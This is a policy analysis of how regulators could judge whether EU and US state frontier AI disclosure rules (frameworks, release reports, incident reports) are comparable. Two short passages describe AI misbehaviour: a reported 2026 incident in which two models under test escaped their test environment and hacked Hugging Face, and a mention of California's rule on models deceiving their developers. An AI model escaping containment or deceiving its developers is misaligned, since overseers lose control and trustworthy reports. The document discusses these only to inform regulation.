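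If Congress adopts this approach, someone will have to decide which state laws are more protective, and the answer could depend on whether they compare single provisions or whole laws. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours. California's 15-day deadline would fail a comparison of single provisions, but it might pass a comparison of whole laws if the rest of SB 53 protected the public better than the federal law. Trahan has not released the full text, so it isn't clear which comparison she intends.

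## What is the outcome of a disclosure duty?

A regulator that judges foreign disclosure rules by outcomes first has to decide what its own disclosure rules are meant to achieve. Capital rules are fairly clearly meant to keep firms able to pay their debts. The aim of disclosure rules is harder to define, because a developer can file a safety report that nobody reads, and people can read a report without any model becoming safer. The regulator can therefore state the outcome at three levels: a document exists, a given recipient knows a given thing by a given time, or models do less harm.

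### Why not just check that the document exists?

If the required outcome is that every developer has a safety framework, almost any document with that title would meet it. A regulator that finds this test too easy to pass will specify what the document must contain, probably taking the list from its own law. It will then look for the same list in the foreign law, and so will be comparing the texts of the two laws rather than their outcomes.

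A document's existence is also weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve developers would have passed a test of whether a framework existed, but their scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, so low scores were likely. But the paper also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

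Climate disclosure has a similar problem. The Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A and Ceres Research Finds Lessons in Initial Voluntary Reports* (2026) describes 154 reports that companies filed under a California climate-risk law before filing was required. Nearly all the reports identified risks, but only 12% quantified the financial effects.

### Why not measure the harm?

A disclosure duty is meant to reduce harm, but harm reduction is as loose a test of a foreign law as "investor protection", and almost any AI safety law would pass it. If the regulator asks for proof that the law reduces harm, nobody can supply it.

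Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a good disclosure law halves it. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is then about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked, and models would have changed greatly in the meantime.

That leaves the middle level, which is what recipients know. A regulator can check this within months, and a foreign law can achieve the same result by requiring different documents.

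### When does disclosure change behaviour?

Disclosed information reduces harm only if someone uses it. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" with two stages. First, the people who receive the information must understand it and change what they do. Then the companies must notice and respond in a way that serves the policy. With restaurant hygiene grades, for example, diners see a bad grade and eat elsewhere, and the restaurant cleans its kitchen to win them back.

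Disclosure duties often don't work as intended. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, which covers eight American systems, concludes that disclosure works only when both the users and the suppliers of the information make it part of their everyday decisions.

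Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance*, Archon Fung and Stephen Kosack judged 11 of 16 experimental transparency projects successful. Success was more likely where people could choose another provider or officials were willing to act. These projects concerned development, so their success rate is a poor guide to AI, but the two conditions are worth checking in any field.

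Regulators, legislators and outside researchers are more likely than consumers to make use of frontier AI disclosures. Few people choose a chatbot based on its biological weapons test results, and the victims of an attack may never have used the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and to let government check companies' claims. On this view, a legislature that uses the disclosures to write a better law the next year has also acted on the information.

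Disclosure can change what companies do even if recipients don't act on it every time. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution when they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had responded. But the companies presumably expected a response, and they would have had no reason to expect one if nobody could respond.

Weil and colleagues also warn that disclosure may be the wrong tool where people haven't agreed how to measure a risk, or where the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. Both could easily be true of frontier AI. That is a reason to have other safety rules as well, and to check what a disclosure duty achieves instead of assuming it works.

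### Five questions for an assessor

The outcome of a disclosure duty is that a named recipient has specified information in time to use it, has good reason to believe it, and can act on it. An assessor can ask a question about each of the five parts of this definition.

| Part | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who has the information, and can they get it without the developer's permission? | Filing records; a trial request for a document |
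| Content | Can a qualified reader answer the questions that the duty exists to answer? | Readers' answers to a fixed list of questions |
| Timing | Did the information arrive before the decision it was meant to inform? | Dates of filings, releases and decisions |
| Reliability | Who besides the developer has checked it, and how often was it wrong? | Audits, repeated tests and corrections |
| Ability to act | What can the recipient do about it, and has it ever done so? | Legal powers, expert staff and past interventions |

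A regulator might state the outcome of a release report like this: "Before a model goes on sale, the safety agency knows how much the model helped in biological weapons tests and what safeguards the developer has added. An outside evaluator has repeated the main test, and the agency has the staff and powers to question the developer." A regime that let developers report a month after release would plainly fail to meet this outcome. But the statement doesn't specify a document's title or headings, so a foreign regime could meet it with different documents.

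In SB 53, the California Legislature stated part of the outcome a disclosure duty should achieve. In a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, it called for standardized reporting to give "the government and the public" information that is "timely and accurate". The finding does not specify what the recipients should learn or what they should be able to do about it.

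The last part needs some care when a regulator compares countries, because a foreign law can't give the regulator any powers at home. If the regulator receives the foreign filing itself, it has to check its own powers and whether the filing arrives in a form that lets it use them. If it relies on the foreign authority to respond, it has to examine that authority's powers and staff.

### What do readers learn from AI developers' documents?

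Content is the part that researchers have studied most. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) asked whether readers could learn what had changed in a framework from the developer's own account of the revision. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Developers had published some account of the changes for eight of these revisions, in which Zhu counted 392 material changes, such as a looser threshold or a weaker promise. The accounts left out 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they named the commitment or its general kind without making clear how it had changed. A reader would therefore have missed the substance of 64% of the material changes.

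In one case, Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of research acceleration that would cross a threshold. The new version referred only to acceleration beyond "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% were hard to spot, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

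Language models did much of the classification in this study, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account described a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Anyone with both versions could find the missing changes with software that compares texts, so an account that misleads a journalist who reads only the announcement can still inform a regulator that keeps every version. Zhu notes that developers can satisfy the revision duties in SB 53 and the EU's Code with accounts that don't list the individual changes.

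Reports on individual models have gaps too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. The researchers found that companies tended to publish the results of risk tests but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

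In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a checklist called STREAM, which sets out what an outside reader needs to know about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. All three reports fell short of the same seven criteria, including one requiring developers to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong.

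They also showed how one missing fact can change what a reader learns. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see modest progress. The researchers added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. An assessor would have discovered this gap by asking readers whether the model was as good as an expert, but not by checking that the report contained a section on biological risk.

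Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Other developers' reports were probably less informative.

### Hard cases

**The regulator gets the facts but the public doesn't.** Whether this achieves the outcome depends on why the public was supposed to know. If researchers are meant to find mistakes in the developer's tests, even a complete confidential filing doesn't achieve it. The CFTC took a similar position about its own access to records in 2013, when it refused to accept a foreign authority's access as a substitute. A regulator should therefore assess disclosure to each recipient separately, and not let disclosure to an agency make up for a lack of disclosure to the public.

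The public and regulators may not need the same facts, however. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that the public receive summaries of how developers use their own models, while regulators and trusted outsiders receive sensitive details, such as how a developer divides its computing power. This seems sensible, as long as the summaries answer the public's questions.

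**A report can come too late for some decisions and still inform others.** The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch day. (It gave no comparable American figures, and the companies may have run other tests privately.) Results for the other 22 came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day, but they could still help a legislature decide what to require next year. A regulator therefore has to specify which decision a report is meant to inform before it can call the report late.

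**A report comes promptly but nobody verifies it.** This may be good enough at first for an incident report, because it is meant to raise an alarm and a developer has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. A report that a model is safe needs more support, since the developer gains from saying so. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. They add that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company does more or less than it writes down.

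A thorough report doesn't prove that the testing was thorough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting tests, warns that a high completeness score reflects the documentation, not the rigour of the test. It's also hard to say how much checking is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should work or how anyone should disclose and act on their results. Until there is more agreement, a regulator could ask for foreign developers to be checked as much as its own are.

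**The developer redacts the decisive fact.** A developer might report that its model scored below the company's limit on a biological weapons test, but black out both the score and the limit. The reader would learn only that the company is satisfied. Counting redacted words would miss this problem, because only two numbers are hidden. An assessor could instead ask someone who has seen the full text whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion.

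Some of these facts are dangerous to publish, so a regime needs a substitute for publishing them. Reed and colleagues treated a detail withheld for security as reported if a third party had vouched for it. The reader has to trust the third party, but that is better than trusting the developer alone. Developers should also give reasons for what they leave out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that readers otherwise can't distinguish a deliberate omission from something the developer never assessed.

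**Readers can't compare companies.** All three reports in the STREAM study used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required the model to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended version, so OpenAI was not concealing anything. But a reader who compared o3's 59% with another company's score on the harder version would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

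Comparability belongs in the outcome only if the recipient has to compare disclosures. An agency with ten inspectors has to compare companies to decide which one to visit, but an agency can decide whether one model needs more safeguards without comparing it to others. Requiring a common test also has a drawback, because companies may concentrate on what it measures. Weil and colleagues report that hospitals that had to disclose some aspects of patient safety could become less safe in ways they did not have to report.

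### Who should state the outcome, and when?

A sceptic could object that this only moves the decision, because whoever writes the five parts can write them so that a favoured country passes. Ratings of AI companies show that the danger is real. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Neither was necessarily wrong. The order changed because Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in published frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered other safety practices.

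The legislature that created the duty is the best body to state its purpose, because it has the authority to decide what the public needs to know. But legislatures write in general terms, as California's finding shows, so the regulator will have to fill in what they leave out. It should publish a draft and let developers, researchers and foreign authorities comment, but none of these groups should decide the final text. Developers would benefit from a vaguely worded outcome, and a foreign authority would benefit from one that describes its own law.

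The regulator should set out these five parts before it examines any foreign law. Under the Codex guidelines on food, an importing country should likewise first state what its own measure achieves. Once officials have read the foreign rules, they can adjust their description of the outcome to fit, perhaps without meaning to. If the CFTC had set out the five parts before it judged the EU's compliance reports, anyone could have noticed when its stated objective no longer included the recipient.

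Stating the outcome early isn't a complete safeguard, because few jurisdictions regulate frontier AI and officials can guess which of them will apply. A stronger check is to ask the same five questions about domestic filings first. The outcome is too strict if domestic developers can't meet it, and too vague if a domestic report with an obvious gap passes easily. The regulator can then revise the statement, as long as it applies the new version to both the domestic and foreign sides.

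## What would each method find if applied to the EU and US frontier AI duties?

California and the EU both want frontier AI developers to write a safety framework, report on each new model and report serious incidents. Either could consider accepting the documents a developer prepares for the other. No official comparison appears to exist, so the findings in this table are original analysis. The table uses the Code of Practice for the EU side because Article 55 of the AI Act is too brief to compare in detail.

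| Rules under assessment | Strict line-by-line | CFTC's four steps, with a defined outcome | Whole regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework, for California | No | Yes, if the developer publishes it | Probably yes |
| EU release report, for California | No | No. The public may see little of it | Probably yes |
| EU incident report, for California | No | Yes for most incidents that both sides cover, with a simultaneous copy | Probably yes |
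| California framework, for the EU | No | Partly. It needs a full copy and additions | No |
| California release report, for the EU | No | No. A summary is not enough | No |
| California incident report, for the EU | No | No. It can come ten days late, and many incidents are missing | No |

### Why strict matching rejects everything

Under a strict comparison, one unmatched item is enough to reject a document. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) doesn't list this among a framework's contents. The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, which SB 53 does not.

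Signatories to the Code must generally update the report on their most capable models every six months, while California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. California's incident form must record whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which isn't on the Code's list.

Strict matching treats a missing forecast of dangerous abilities the same way as a missing paragraph about standards. But the forecast could give a regulator months to prepare, while the paragraph would rarely change anyone's decision.

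### Frameworks and release reports

The CFTC described its own requirement, stated the objective, listed the foreign rules and then decided whether they met that objective. The objective of California's framework duty, stated in terms of the five-part outcome, might be that before a model goes on sale, the public and the state can read how the developer decides whether it is too dangerous, and can check whether the developer does what it said it would.

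An EU framework comes close on content, covering the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and who is responsible for them. But the developer gives the full text only to the AI Office, and publishes a summary if one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Readers in California can't learn anything from a confidential filing, however thorough it is. The CFTC took the same view of dealers' records in 2013.

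California could close this gap by requiring the developer to publish its EU framework, with only the redactions SB 53 allows. The developer would still save the work of writing a second framework. California should keep this condition even though developers already publish their frameworks, because SB 53 now requires them to, and some might stop if California accepted the EU filing instead.

The same condition would achieve almost nothing for release reports. California requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, so a condition requiring them to publish a summary of the EU report would restate the Californian duty. A developer can already use material from its EU report in that summary without a finding of comparability.

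The AI Office reads these documents for a different purpose: it has to judge whether the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable are convincing. It can download a Californian framework, but the published version may omit the decisive passages. The developer could fix that by sending the full text, and could add sections on large-scale manipulation and the level of risk it accepts. A Californian release report would need much more work, because California requires the developer to summarise its tests but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

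### One breach under four laws

The California Legislature itself stated the objective of incident reports, which is to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" so that they can monitor, assess and respond to them.

Comparing California's incident duties with the EU's requires care in choosing the EU rule. The EU's duty on frontier developers is in Article 55 of the AI Act. A note by the law firm Freshfields explains that this duty is distinct from the one on providers of high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. However, Freshfields' summary *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025) uses the high-risk duty when it says California's incident duties "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's. Fine, a corporate privacy lawyer, makes the same comparison in the opinion article *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

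Suppose it is 2028, when all four laws apply in full. A thief copies the weights of a large developer's model and uses the copy to attack a clinic's computers. The attack interrupts a patient's treatment and seriously injures her, but the clinic restores its systems the same day. The developer learns all this on day 0 and sends each report at the last permitted moment. Nobody else is in danger.

The theft of the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. It is also a critical safety incident under the state laws because it led to an injury.

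| Authority | Deadline | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 5 days | Nothing | Nothing | Who was hurt, how the attack happened, which model was involved, how the developer is responding | No more than on day 5 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use |
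| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nothing | First report | No more than on day 3 | No more than on day 3 |
| Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Nothing | First report | No more than on day 3 | No more than on day 3 |

California therefore learns of the breach ten days after the AI Office and twelve days after the other two states. If the incident is still unresolved, the developer must also send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks, with the first due by day 33. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send the AI Office a final report analysing the causes. California allows the developer to amend its report but doesn't require it to.

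### What a simultaneous copy would fix

If California accepted the EU report on condition that the developer sent the state a copy at the same time, its officials would learn of the incident on day 5 instead of day 15. If the condition covered later updates, they would get those too. The developer would only need to add why the incident qualifies under Californian law and whether it involved internal use. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, so California would know roughly what the reports would contain.

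The same condition doesn't work in reverse. If the EU accepted the Californian report with a simultaneous copy, the AI Office would receive it on day 15, ten days after the EU deadline. A finding in California's favour would also need a shorter deadline, and the developer would then mostly be following the EU rule.

These results depend on which two laws are compared. For example, New York's reporting deadline is two days earlier than the EU's, so a copy of the EU report would reach New York late, but a copy of New York's report would reach the AI Office before it was due.

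Even California could not rely on the EU report for everything. If the thief were still threatening patients, SB 53 would require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code has no deadline that short, so California would have to keep its own. It would also have to keep its rule on models that deceive their developers, since such an incident may cause none of the harms that trigger an EU report.

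The EU would lose more by accepting Californian reports, because California doesn't require a report when model weights are stolen but nobody is hurt. A gap of this kind appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says, citing Politico, that the state's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, but it isn't clear that the reporting duty covers a model that is not yet on the EU market. Tech Policy Press notes that the EU hasn't fully specified its criteria for a serious incident.

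Sending California a copy carries some legal risk for the developer, even though the document already exists. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this principle will hold in practice even in Europe. The principle doesn't bind California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, and California can also pass incident reports on to the federal government. Developers might therefore write more guardedly for two authorities than for one, and the AI Office would then get a worse report because of California's condition.

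### Judging each regime as a whole

A regulator that compared whole regimes would probably accept the EU's rules and reject California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU rules cover a wider range of models, risks and harms than any current state law. The EU's fines are also much larger, and its rules require developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them.

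If California accepted compliance with the EU rules in place of its own, the public would lose the right to read each developer's framework, and officials would no longer receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use. An overall judgement in the EU's favour would hide both losses, because the EU's stronger duty to mitigate would outweigh them even though it does nothing to inform Californians.

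Whether risk mitigation can make up for missing disclosure depends on what SB 53 is for. Suppose a developer halves a model's risk but publishes nothing. It may have done what the EU wanted, but nobody outside the company and the AI Office can check its work. The California Legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. It therefore knew that disclosure and care differ, and chose to require disclosure, so a Californian regulator should not accept EU mitigation as a substitute for disclosure.

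A developer that publishes an honest account of a dangerous model informs the AI Office but doesn't make the model safer. The EU could accept a Californian document as disclosure and still require the developer to mitigate the risks, but only if it judges the two duties separately instead of giving one answer for the whole regime.

The answer also depends on which rules are counted as part of the regime. Fine compares SB 53 with the entire AI Act, including its rules for businesses that merely use AI, and finds few similarities except that both are governance frameworks. CSIS compares only the rules for frontier models and finds broad agreement on how to govern them, but disagreement about which models and risks to cover.

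That disagreement would leave some models with no Californian report for the AI Office to accept, because they are above the EU's computing threshold but below California's. CSIS counted about fifteen such models in May 2026, and three above California's threshold. These figures come from Epoch AI's estimates and may miss recent models.

### Can a voluntary code count?

The positive findings for the EU depend on the Code, which developers need not sign. The CFTC did not let dealers volunteer to follow a foreign law in place of American rules. If California took the same position strictly, it would have to compare its rules with Article 55 alone. Article 55's "without undue delay" would then replace the Code's five-day deadline, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a report on day 16 met that standard.

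The CFTC's position makes most sense when nobody supervises the voluntary promise. Nobody supervises the promise of a company that signs the Code but offers no model in the EU, so California should not accept its signature. If a signatory does offer a model there, Article 55 binds it and the AI Office uses the Code to assess its compliance. But a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, and under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

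California's clause on federal standards already makes even non-binding guidance enforceable against a developer that declares it will follow the guidance. If the Legislature extended the clause to the Code, California could enforce the five-day deadline itself, whether or not the deadline was binding in Europe.

A developer can already produce part of this effect on its own by promising in its Californian framework to report breaches within five days. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such promises are legally binding. But the developer would still have to meet California's own reporting rules, so it would gain no relief.

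A company such as Meta, which has not signed the Code but must comply with Article 55, would need a separate assessment of whatever methods it uses instead. California could avoid this work by limiting its finding to signatories, but the finding would then depend on whether a company had signed the Code rather than on the outcome it achieved.

### Too little enforcement to judge

The CFTC's standard also covers supervision and enforcement, and neither side has much of a record on these yet. By early December 2026, the European Commission had been able to use its enforcement powers for only four months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

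An absence of incident reports over such a short period proves very little. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of a reportable incident in a year. The chance that none of them has one in four months is 0.9^(10/3), or about 70%. An assessor who saw no reports could not tell whether developers were hiding incidents or had none.

The assessor can still check each authority's legal powers, how many technical staff it has, and whether it has asked developers difficult questions about their first reports. The SEC relied on this kind of evidence when it considered how much attention French supervisors planned to give each dealer. Such evidence would support a finding that an authority can supervise developers, but not that it does so well.

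### Who has asked for recognition?

OpenAI proposed a form of recognition before SB 53 became law. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, it asked California to consider developers compliant with state requirements if they signed up to a suitable outside framework (OpenAI, 2025). In its own summary, OpenAI proposed that developers could qualify by signing the EU's Code or by entering a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. It argued that state rules work best when they complement federal and global ones, and that California should avoid burdening smaller developers.

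nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter article, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" in the language of harmonization. The charge has some force, because OpenAI had already signed the Code and would have gained an exemption without doing anything new. The proposal also depended on signing, not on complying. The SEC, by contrast, requires dealers to comply with the foreign rules that replace its own. CAISI agreements are an even weaker substitute for public disclosure. By June 2026, CSIS reports, five companies had agreements to let CAISI test their models before release, but a test for the government doesn't tell the public what it found.

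The point about smaller developers is a better argument for simple rules than for recognition. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties under SB 53, so it would save little work if California accepted its EU documents. It could save more if the EU accepted its Californian documents, but those would contain almost nothing about risk.

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter, and the law did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California to strengthen the law. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. Recognition could lower those costs for firms that operate in both places, but it would also help OpenAI.

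Reciprocity between the EU and the US government looks unlikely for now. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the US administration as a staunch opponent of the EU's approach, and quotes Vice President JD Vance's call for international regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it". The administration has also opposed state AI laws, so it has little reason to negotiate for the EU to accept California's. CSIS is more hopeful about agreement on the rules themselves, because many of the same companies and experts helped shape both sets. But it recommends using the common elements in a federal law rather than recognising foreign filings.

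A regulator that finds foreign rules comparable still needs the legal power to recognise disclosures made under them. Developers can reuse evidence even if the regulator lacks that power. A company that hasn't signed the Code may show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and could submit its Californian framework and test results as evidence. The AI Office would then judge those documents under EU law, without having to decide whether California's law is good enough.
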